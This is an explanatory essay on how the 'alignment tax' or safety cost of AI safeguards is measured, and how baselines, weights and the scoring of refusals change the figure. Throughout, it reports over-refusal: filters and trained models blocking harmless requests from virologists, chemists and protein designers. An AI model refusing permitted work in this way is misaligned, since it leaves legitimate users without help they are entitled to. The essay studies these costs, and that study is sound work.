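# How the way losses are added up changes the measured cost of AI safety measures

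## What a safety measure costs, and how the cost becomes one number

A safety measure, or safeguard, is anything a developer adds to an AI system to prevent harm. Some safeguards are part of the model, as when a company trains a chatbot to decline requests for help with a weapon. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that screens requests or a rule that only vetted customers may use the system. Many safeguards also hinder harmless work. For example, a filter that stops questions about making a virus more dangerous may also stop questions from people who develop vaccines. A safeguard's safety cost is the usefulness lost because of it. Researchers also call this the alignment tax or the safety tax.

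People who argue about safeguards tend to want this cost as a single figure, and getting one takes several decisions. Someone has to choose a baseline, which is the system or situation to measure the loss against, such as the same model without the safeguard. They also have to choose a unit of count for adding up the losses, such as a request, a session, a task or a user. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Each session counts once in that figure, whether it contains one request or fifty.

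The remaining decision is the aggregation rule, which combines many separate losses into one number and sets the weight each loss gets. If b is the baseline's success rate on some unit and s is the success rate with the safeguard, the loss on that unit is L = b − s. The average loss multiplies each L by its weight, with weights that sum to 1, and adds up the results. The worst-case loss is the largest L in a stated set. A tail average, the mean loss over the worst-affected share, falls between the two. An evaluation can also combine less and report a list of losses, either the per-task loss for each kind of task or the per-user loss for each person or group, given what they use the system for.

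### The alignment tax

In the older name "alignment tax", "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people want. The earliest example in Wiktionary's entry for the term is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

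The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists a February 2017 piece by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment adds. Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a project that cut every corner, or two years longer if that was less. A delay like this is already a single quantity, so it doesn't need to be averaged.

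Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release, which was about nine months for GPT-3. A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. The discussion below covers only the performance tax.

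Leike defines the performance tax separately for each capability. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on capability X, and the more aligned model performs at a lower level Z′, there is a performance tax on X. InstructGPT had a performance tax on some standard tests of question answering and translation, where it at first scored lower than the original model. Engineers call such a drop a capability regression, and OpenAI removed most of it by mixing some of the original training text back in. Leike also counts lost uses as a performance tax, such as when OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder.

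This gives a separate tax for each capability but no total. Leike also proposed converting the loss into money, by measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs to regain its old performance. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. If it has to produce four answers on 10% of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30%, since the model uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computing. That figure is an average over all tasks. A tenth of them need 300% more computing, and the rest need no extra.

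### What the baseline does to the answer

A safety measure can even have a negative cost, if it makes the model more useful. Leike reports that people judging answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to an original GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because raw language models are hard to steer to do anything useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the same point about GPT-4, which is far more useful than its raw version, and treats training on human ratings as an alignment method whose gains in usefulness make up for its cost.

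One reader objected in the comments that this was the wrong comparison. Raters reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless, and the reader doubted that a model would lose any ability if raters rewarded helpfulness alone. Compared with that model, one also trained for harmlessness would still be less useful, because it refuses some requests. Both sides can be right, since the original comparison starts from the raw model and the reader's starts from a trained model without the safety component. The second kind of baseline is needed to decide whether to keep a particular safeguard, because gains from the rest of the training would otherwise hide the loss it causes.

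Such a baseline is rarely public, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas including biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, so those safeguards lowered the score by 3.7 percentage points.

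That is the right comparison for engineers who want to know what their filters do, but a customer might choose a different one. Anthropic's case for releasing the model to everyone rested on the safeguards, so without them an ordinary customer may have had to use the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is not Mythos-class. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the same test, so compared with it, the guarded model is a gain of 1.6 points.

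### Scoring a refused request

Many safeguards work by declining requests. When a safeguard blocks or diverts a harmless request, it produces a false positive. When the model itself refuses something safe to answer, researchers call it over-refusal. Either one leaves a test question unanswered, and the tester can score that question in three ways: count it as a failure, leave it out of the count, or score a substitute model's answer.

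The simplest method is to score refusals as failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a test that uses Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every refusal as a wrong answer so that all results have the same denominator. This also tends to happen by default, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test software, where a refused task typically scores zero and is then indistinguishable from a genuine failure, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. This scoring makes sense because a refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't separate refusals from a model's inability to do the task. Some of the answers marked wrong in *JMed48k* came from models that correctly pointed out that a question's figure was missing, after the researchers had deliberately removed it.

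*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade other material, shows how much counting refusals as formatting errors can raise the measured failure rate. Out of 1,000 calls to Anthropic's Sonnet model on medical items, 583 produced a verdict, 249 a refusal and 168 a reply in the wrong format. The failure rate is 41.7% if refusals are counted with the formatting errors, but 22.4% among the 751 calls the model did not refuse.

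The lower figure comes from leaving refusals out. This isolates ability, but models that refuse different questions are then scored on different tests. To correct for this, *JudgeSense* recomputed its scores on the 187 of 250 items that all three of its models had answered, and the results barely changed. But this method needs enough shared items. When LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological data analysis, ran the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. The refusals clustered in areas such as pathogen biology, so the remaining tasks differed in difficulty from the full set, and LatchBio found it quite difficult to compare the model numerically with another Claude model. A more basic objection to leaving refusals out when measuring a safety cost is that they are a large part of that cost.

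The third approach uses a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can set this up. A tester can do the same and count the fallback model's answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) scored the same runs twice, once counting those answers and once marking every task the fallback model helped with as a failure. The score on Vals AI's overall index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%. On one test, SRE Bench, it fell from 22.90% to 10.69%, because the fallback model had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks.

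Evaluators have not settled on one approach. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how they handled Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted refusals as failures. The team behind the Agents' Last Exam test reported a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, and 22.0% when it also included tasks that used the fallback.

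The sensible way to score a flagged request depends on what the user would have received, which can differ between users of the same model. Anthropic explains that in its own apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to the substitute automatically. Developers who connect their software to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The fallback score therefore describes what users of the apps experience, but for a developer without a fallback, a refusal is a failure.

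### One filter, several correct costs

Suppose a company runs a model with 1,000 users, who all send the same number of requests. Of these users, 600 use it only for coding, 300 only for writing, 90 only for health questions and 10 only for virology questions. All their requests are harmless. The company then adds a filter against biological misuse.

| Task | Users | Success before | Success after | Loss (points) |
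|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
| Writing | 300 | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
| Health | 90 | 85% | 80% | 5 |
| Virology | 10 | 70% | 10% | 60 |

The average loss per request is 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.05 points. Counting the failures gives the same result. If 1,000 users each send 100 requests, 9,000 requests are about health, of which 450 newly fail, and 1,000 are about virology, of which 600 newly fail. That makes 1,050 extra failures in 100,000 requests, and more than half of them fall on 1% of the users.

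The average loss across the four tasks, weighted equally, is (0 + 0 + 5 + 60) ÷ 4 = 16.25 points. Only the weights in the formula have changed, and virology now counts for a quarter of the total instead of a hundredth. The loss on the worst task is 60 points, and 900 of the 1,000 users lose nothing.

All of these figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to know how many more of its customers' requests will fail should use 1.05 points. Someone comparing the model's breadth before and after, regardless of how popular each task is, has reason to use 16.25 points, although no user in the example experiences a loss of that size. A virologist deciding whether to renew a subscription cares about the 60-point loss. Someone who wants to know how many people the filter affects at all should use 100 in 1,000.

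Everyone here sends the same number of requests, so averaging over users gives the same 1.05 points as averaging over requests, and it is easy to overlook which one is being used. If virology users each sent ten times as many requests as other users, the average over requests would rise to about 5.9 points, while the average over users would stay at 1.05 because the same people would lose the same amounts.

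The scoring of refusals matters just as much. Suppose that the filter does nothing except block requests, that it stops one in 17 health questions and six in seven virology questions, and that the blocked questions are no harder than the rest. With every block scored as a failure, this produces exactly the success rates in the table. Now let the company add a fallback model that succeeds on 68% of the blocked health questions and 35% of the blocked virology questions. Success on health recovers to 84% and on virology to 40%. With each task's loss weighted as before, the same filter then has these costs, in points:

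| How refusals are scored | Average over requests | Average over tasks | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 1.05 | 16.25 | 60 |
| Left out of the count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced by fallback answers | 0.39 | 7.75 | 30 |

The zeros are also calculated correctly, because the model answers the questions that still reach it exactly as well as before. But they leave out the loss to a virology user when the filter blocks most of that user's questions.

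## The average loss

As a formula, the average loss over n units is

average loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on unit i and wᵢ is its weight. Evaluators can choose the weights in several ways. Equal weights give each of n benchmarks a weight of 1/n, whatever it tests. Traffic weights use each task's share of real requests. Value weights multiply that share by what a successful answer is worth, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

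The earlier biology filter example gave averages for equal weights and traffic weights. To add value weights, suppose a successful answer is worth $2 in coding and health, $1 in writing and $20 in virology.

| Task | Loss (points) | Equal weight | Traffic weight | Value weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0 | 25% | 60% | 63.8% |
| Writing | 0 | 25% | 30% | 16.0% |
| Health | 5 | 25% | 9% | 9.6% |
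| Virology | 60 | 25% | 1% | 10.6% |
| **Average loss** | | **16.25** | **1.05** | **6.9** |

Researchers outside the AI companies often use equal weights because they can't see the traffic. But a subject's weight then depends on how many benchmarks people have built for it. If someone adds a second coding benchmark to this suite, and the filter doesn't affect that one either, the average loss falls from 16.25 to 13 points.

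Weighting by traffic gives the right count of failed requests, but the safeguard can change the traffic. If half the virologists cancel their subscriptions because of the filter, virology's share of requests halves and the average loss drops from 1.05 to about 0.75 points. The filter then appears to do less harm because it has driven customers away. A company can avoid this by weighting by the traffic from before it added the filter.

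Weighting answers by their value comes closest to what most people mean by a cost. In the example, the filter removes 6.9% of the value the model would provide if every answer succeeded. But nobody has a reliable list of what answers are worth, and the dollar amounts here are invented.

### One difference on a whole test suite

Research papers on safety training usually define the tax with a single subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

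tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a whole suite of general tests. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning alone, and if the score holds steady or rises, it counts no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. That wording rules out a tax of zero before anyone has measured it.

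The formula leaves open how Φ should combine the tests, and a lot depends on that. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on safety data. They ran ten tests before and after, four on safety and six on general abilities. Here are three summaries of that one training run:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean change on the six general tests, in points | −3.3 |
| Mean relative change on the six general tests | −16.7% |
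| Mean relative change on all ten tests | +33.9% |

Sun and colleagues publish the last figure as a compact measure of the overall trade-off, and the other two can be calculated from their published scores. Relative change divides each loss by the baseline score, which gives the most weight to tests the model was already bad at. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the score fell by only 2.5 points, from 3.33% to 0.79%, a relative loss of 76%. On another test, AdvGLUE, the score fell by 8.1 points, a relative loss of only 10%. Among the gains, one safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, and that test alone accounts for 30 of the 33.9 points of average gain.

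This affects which method wins. Sun and colleagues propose a training method that removes from each safety update the part likely to interfere with general abilities. Its average gain is 39.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary safety training. If SimpleQA is left out, ordinary training wins by 46.2% to 42.5%. The new method does better on the plain mean of the six general tests, losing 1.2 points while ordinary training loses 3.3. Sun and colleagues rightly warn readers to interpret the average gain together with the individual scores.

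A small change in a plain mean can still be hard to interpret. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text. They describe the safety tax as minimal because the equal-weight mean of seven benchmarks fell by 2–4 points, although single benchmarks fell by as much as 11. They could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Few papers address this problem. In a review of 445 benchmark articles cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

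### A large average loss in reasoning

*Safety Tax* (2025), which popularized that term for reasoning models, reports much bigger losses. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained three of them, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, to refuse harmful questions, making five passes over 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning before the answer.

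To measure reasoning, Huang and colleagues averaged accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). To measure harmfulness, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B:

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.70% |
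| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.31% | 30.80% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.49% | 0.80% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, to below the model's level before any reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points. For each point of harmfulness removed, reasoning accuracy fell by 0.52 points with DirectRefusal and 0.24 points with SafeChain.

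The average loss also depends on how the tests are weighted. AIME24 has only 30 questions, compared with 198 in the GPQA set and 500 in MATH500, yet each test counts for a third of the average. Three more wrong answers on AIME24 therefore account for nearly half of SafeChain's 7.1-point loss. Counting every question equally reduces SafeChain's loss to 5.2 points and raises DirectRefusal's to 36.8. DirectRefusal causes a far larger loss either way, so the paper's main comparison doesn't depend on the weighting.

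The size of the tax varied between models, which Huang and colleagues compared only on GPQA. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1.0 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points without making the model safer, and LIMO's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards.

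The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its training method was crude. The safety training included no general material, whereas OpenAI removed most of InstructGPT's losses by mixing original training text back in. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several gentler methods that researchers have found since, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training.

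### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

A filter outside the model leaves the model's abilities intact, so its drawbacks are blocked requests and extra computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both for a system at Anthropic. The system uses separate models, called classifiers, to read requests and replies and stop exchanges that seem to involve forbidden weapons information. The classifiers learn from artificial examples that another model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics.

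An early prototype of Anthropic's safety classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the computing power required and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

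The appendices contain much higher rates for chemistry:

| Sample | Harmless material blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (increase in refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from real chatbot users | 3.4% (beyond the model's own refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

These figures are compatible because the rate for all traffic is an average of the rates for different kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves chemistry as hard as GPQA's. At a false-positive rate of 26.05%, those conversations would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five such conversations, and the classifiers would block one or two. Even if hard chemistry caused the entire 0.38-point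 increase, it would make up only about 1.5% of conversations.

Anthropic needs the traffic figure to predict how many users will complain, and the GPQA figure would be a very poor guide to that. The GPQA figure is more useful to a research chemist. GPQA questions aren't a sample of a chemist's daily work, but they resemble it much more closely than a random Claude.ai conversation does.

Sharma and colleagues also used averages to design the system. They chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives within set limits on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the limits applied to expert chemistry, so the system could meet all of them and still block a quarter of the GPQA questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate to the classifiers'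 limited understanding of technical material. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less computing. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computing. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computing and a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's.

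That 87% drop is measured from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is only about 32%. The saving in computing is more convincing, since the new system needs 3.5% of the computing that their version of the old one did. The effect on chemists is less clear. Tested alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the paper has no updated figure to compare with the 26.05%.

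### How the choice of test questions sets the average

Most benchmarks contain few questions that could set off a safeguard. If t is the share of such questions in a test and ℓ is the average loss on them, a filter that affects nothing else lowers the overall score by t × ℓ. Chemistry makes up about 300 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. Blocking 1.5% of the chemistry questions would lower the overall MMLU score by at most about 0.03 points, too little to notice.

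Over-refusal test sets have the opposite design, with t close to 1. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), XSTest contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts. A model that refuses many of these prompts is failing on them, but few users send a stream of requests chosen to sound dangerous.

A low rate can be hard to interpret too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, with little room left to show differences between models. Jordan logged blocks by a provider's filter separately from the model's own refusals. A tester who counted only the refusals would miss those blocks.

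Converting such a rate into an average for users requires knowing how common these requests are. Suppose a model and its filter together refuse 20% of the prompts in an over-refusal set. If one real request in 200 resembled those prompts, such requests would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. If one in 20 did, they would add 1 percentage point. Companies can estimate this share from their traffic, but outsiders mostly can't.

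Averaging several over-refusal sets doesn't solve this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the plain average of the refusal rates on 962 OR-Bench prompts and 214 XSTest prompts, so each XSTest prompt counts about 4.5 times as much as an OR-Bench prompt. A model that refused 10% of the OR-Bench prompts and 2% of the XSTest prompts would score 6% by this method and 8.5% if every prompt counted equally. Neither figure estimates what users experience, and either can hide differences between languages.

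An over-refusal set is more useful for comparing models on identical prompts, unless it is saturated. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, which ranged from benign to potentially dangerous, and the refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Because every model got the same prompts, the choice of prompts can't explain the difference. That difference matters a great deal to a protein designer choosing a model, even if protein design has almost no effect on the average over all traffic.

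### The argument for averaging

Even with perfect data and sensible weights, the case for using the average to decide whether a safeguard is worth having rests on three premises: losses to different people are comparable, gains to some people can offset losses to others, and total welfare is what ultimately matters. For a fixed group of people, total welfare is average welfare times the number of people, so whatever raises one raises the other.

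One objection to comparing losses is that some failed requests matter more than others. A refusal may delay a student by a minute and a drug developer by a week. Losses can also compound. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated research pipeline stops the whole pipeline. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of blocking each step, a 30-step job fails about 26% of the time.

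Defenders of averaging can reply that these are reasons to choose better units and weights, such as counting completed jobs instead of requests and weighting each job by its value. Money is a flawed measure of value, because a drug company can pay more than a student who needs the answer just as badly. But refusing to compare losses at all would leave no way to approve a safeguard that makes anyone worse off, and almost every safeguard does. Regulators who use net-benefit tests also make rough comparisons like these.

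Offsetting one person's loss with another person's benefit is harder to defend. The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up welfare treats a society like one person. A person may reasonably accept pain at the dentist for healthier teeth later, because they get the benefit themselves. But when a filter blocks a virologist's work, a coder's uninterrupted service does not compensate the virologist.

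One reply is that the virologist also benefits if the filter prevents a pandemic. Another is that society makes many such decisions, and if different people lose each time, almost everyone can gain overall. The second reply is weak for AI safeguards because the same people tend to lose each time, as biologists do with each new biology filter. That reply is stronger if the company compensates them, for instance by giving vetted researchers access to a version without the filter.

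The best-known arguments for total welfare come from the economist John Harsanyi, published in the 1950s. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who must choose between policies without knowing which member of society they will be. If the observer is equally likely to be any of n people, their expected welfare is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n, where uᵢ is the welfare of person i. A rational observer would therefore choose the policy with the highest average welfare.

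Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't rely on the observer. If individuals and society all follow the standard rules of rational choice under risk, and society's preferences match its members' whenever they all agree, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual welfare. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so choosing them still requires some way to compare one person's welfare with another's.

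Critics object that a total ignores how losses are distributed. With the biology filter from the example, 10 users lose 60 points each, 90 lose 5 points each and the other 900 lose nothing. The average loss is 1.05 points, lower than with a filter that makes all 1,000 users lose 2 points each. But a cautious observer might well accept a guaranteed loss of 2 points to avoid a 1% chance of losing 60.

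Harsanyi's framework can accommodate that caution because it averages welfare, not success rates. Suppose that harm to a user grows with the square of the loss, so that losing 60 points is 3,600 times as bad as losing one. The biology filter's average harm is then 0.09 × 25 + 0.01 × 3,600 = 38.25, while the other filter's is 4, and the ranking reverses. Even after this adjustment, some critics would give extra priority to the people who lose most. But even without that priority, Harsanyi's argument justifies averaging benchmark points or refusal rates only if the harm to each person grows in proportion to the points they lose.

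## The loss on each task

A per-task report lists the losses on each kind of task separately instead of averaging them, so nobody has to choose weights. For the biology filter in the earlier example, the losses are 0 points for coding, 0 for writing, 5 for health and 60 for virology.

The standard historical case is InstructGPT, which people preferred to GPT-3 although it lost ground on some tests. The 2022 paper that introduced it described these drops as "minimal regressions", as Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, notes. Lin and colleagues later measured the trade-off more systematically in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), where RLHF is training on people's ratings of answers. By Young's account, they got the best results by averaging the weights, the numbers that define a model, from before and after that training:

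new weights = (1 − a) × weights before + a × weights after.

Setting a to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. Lin and colleagues also tried using a different value of a for each layer.

### Answers lost and answers gained

A task's score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 health questions right. After safety training, it gets 10 of those 70 wrong and 10 of the other 30 right. The score is still 70%, so the loss on the task is zero, but anyone who relied on one of the 10 answers that became wrong is worse off.

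An answer that was right before a change and wrong after it is a negative flip. The term comes from work on image classifiers at Amazon by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They argued that consistency between versions of a system can matter as much in practice as its overall error rate, and they trained new models to imitate the old one most closely on the images it had classified correctly. The opposite change, from wrong to right, is a positive flip. On a test with n questions,

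change in score = (positive flips − negative flips) ÷ n.

Very different updates can therefore have the same net effect. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two updates with the same net loss, although one has 1 negative flip in 10 samples and the other has 3.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to compressed language models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. They found that answers flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar proportions, so accuracy stayed steady even though the behavior users saw often changed significantly. Engineers had usually taken steady accuracy as a sign that compression had changed little. The compressed models were also significantly worse at open-ended writing. Researchers have since counted flips on a much larger scale.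 *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), for example, describes a study of 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

Ordinary updates cause flips too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test:

| Update | Change in score (points) | Right answers before | Of these, wrong after |
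|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (25%) |

The Llama score barely moved because about 259 other answers went from wrong to right. Even with the Gemma update, a large improvement, a quarter of the old model's right answers became wrong.

Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old models got fewer than half of the questions right. Sheng and Lu found that on multiple-choice tests, flips were concentrated among answers the old model had given with low confidence. Qwen2.5 solved most of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the update to Qwen3 lost only 31 of its 1,196 right answers.

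Chance can also produce flips when nothing about the model has changed. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, then in two independent attempts it will be right first and wrong second 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), which looks like a negative flip. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) deals with a related problem by rerunning an uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently and counting the flips. Only flips beyond that number are evidence of damage from compression. Another remedy is to ask each question many times, which Cacioli (2026), cited by Sheng and Lu, considers more reliable than comparing single answers.

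In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) counted flips after teaching a model to abstain when a question about an image has no valid answer. This training is close to a safeguard. Each method started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Zhang then tested for damage on 5,626 answerable questions.

| Method | Change in score (points) | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions |
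|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.6% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | −0.37 | 62 | 41 | 64.7% |
| Ordinary abstention training | −1.90 | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |
| ReFrain | −0.14 | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |

EmbLoRA retrains the model with an added signal about how well the text matches the image. This changed 103 answers, for a net loss of 21 correct answers, or 0.37 points. The model lost 17 (30%) of the 57 correct answers it had just learned in earlier training, but under 1% of its other correct answers.

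ReFrain, Zhang's own method, doesn't change the model, but replaces its answer with "none of the above" when a separate score suggests that the question is unanswerable. Zhang set the cutoff so that ReFrain would lose at most 0.5% of answers on a separate set of questions. One reason to limit lost answers instead of the net change is that users of an existing product notice when something that used to work stops working. But the 41 answers that EmbLoRA corrected also help users, and a limit on lost answers doesn't count them. Protecting old answers can also interfere with learning. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that a method for preserving an image classifier's old answers may leave it worse at new categories.

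### Three tasks after the same training

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measures how much losses can differ between tasks. Yuan gave preference training to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model already trained on questions about US companies' financial filings. In preference training, a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the better answer was long and analytical, and the worse one was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references. The other 171 pairs contrasted a correct request to a software tool with a request to the wrong tool. An added term in the training objective kept the model likely to produce the preferred answers. Training adjusted only added weights, equal to 0.034% of the model's total.

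Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. Extraction meant pulling a company's stock symbol, a section number and a filing date out of a passage. Tool calling meant writing a correctly formatted request to a tool, and routing meant labeling a question with one of five categories. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run. Yuan fixed the analysis plan after pilot runs on two of the seeds and before running the other six.

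The main analysis was an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the change is at least as big as some margin and passes a task only if the data rule that out. Yuan chose a margin of 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions, and acknowledged that this was a judgment call. An ordinary significance test assumes no change at the start, so a small or noisy study can easily miss a real loss and report "no significant difference".

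A task passes if the 90% confidence interval for its change lies entirely within a margin of −5 to +5 points. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 5 points or more and one against a gain of 5 points or more. Yuan required two such intervals to lie within the margin, one for variation between training runs and one for variation between questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay within the margin.

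| Task | Before | After | Change (points) | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calling | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

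The mean of the three changes is −11.4 points, which is not close to the change on any single task. It is about 20 times the loss on extraction, three times the loss on tool calling, and a little more than a third of the loss on routing.

Both intervals for tool calling exclude zero, so the model got worse at it, but the data can't rule out a loss of more than 5 points. Across the eight runs, the model lost 45 right answers on this task and gained none. Five questions accounted for 28 of those losses, which helps to explain the uncertainty. More training runs wouldn't narrow the interval much, because it mainly reflects which 160 questions were in the test. On extraction, the model lost 22 right answers and gained 15.

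Routing got worse in every run, losing 16.9 to 45.0 points. By the end of training, about 11% of the model's outputs on this task were not valid labels and another 26% were the wrong label. Yuan suspects that learning to prefer long analytical answers interfered with giving a bare label, but three tasks are too few to test this.

The scoring method could have produced a false alarm. About halfway through training, accuracy on extraction appeared to fall to 61.6% because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Counting such answers as correct raised accuracy to 98.8%. This is the right scoring if a person reads the output, but a program that accepts only the exact text would still fail.

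A list of separate losses can also understate the damage when one task feeds into another. If a product first routes each question and then extracts the answer, and errors at the two steps are independent, its success rate falls from 0.9375 × 0.975 = 91.4% to 0.6359 × 0.9695 = 61.7%. The loss is almost 30 points, even for a customer who only wants extraction.

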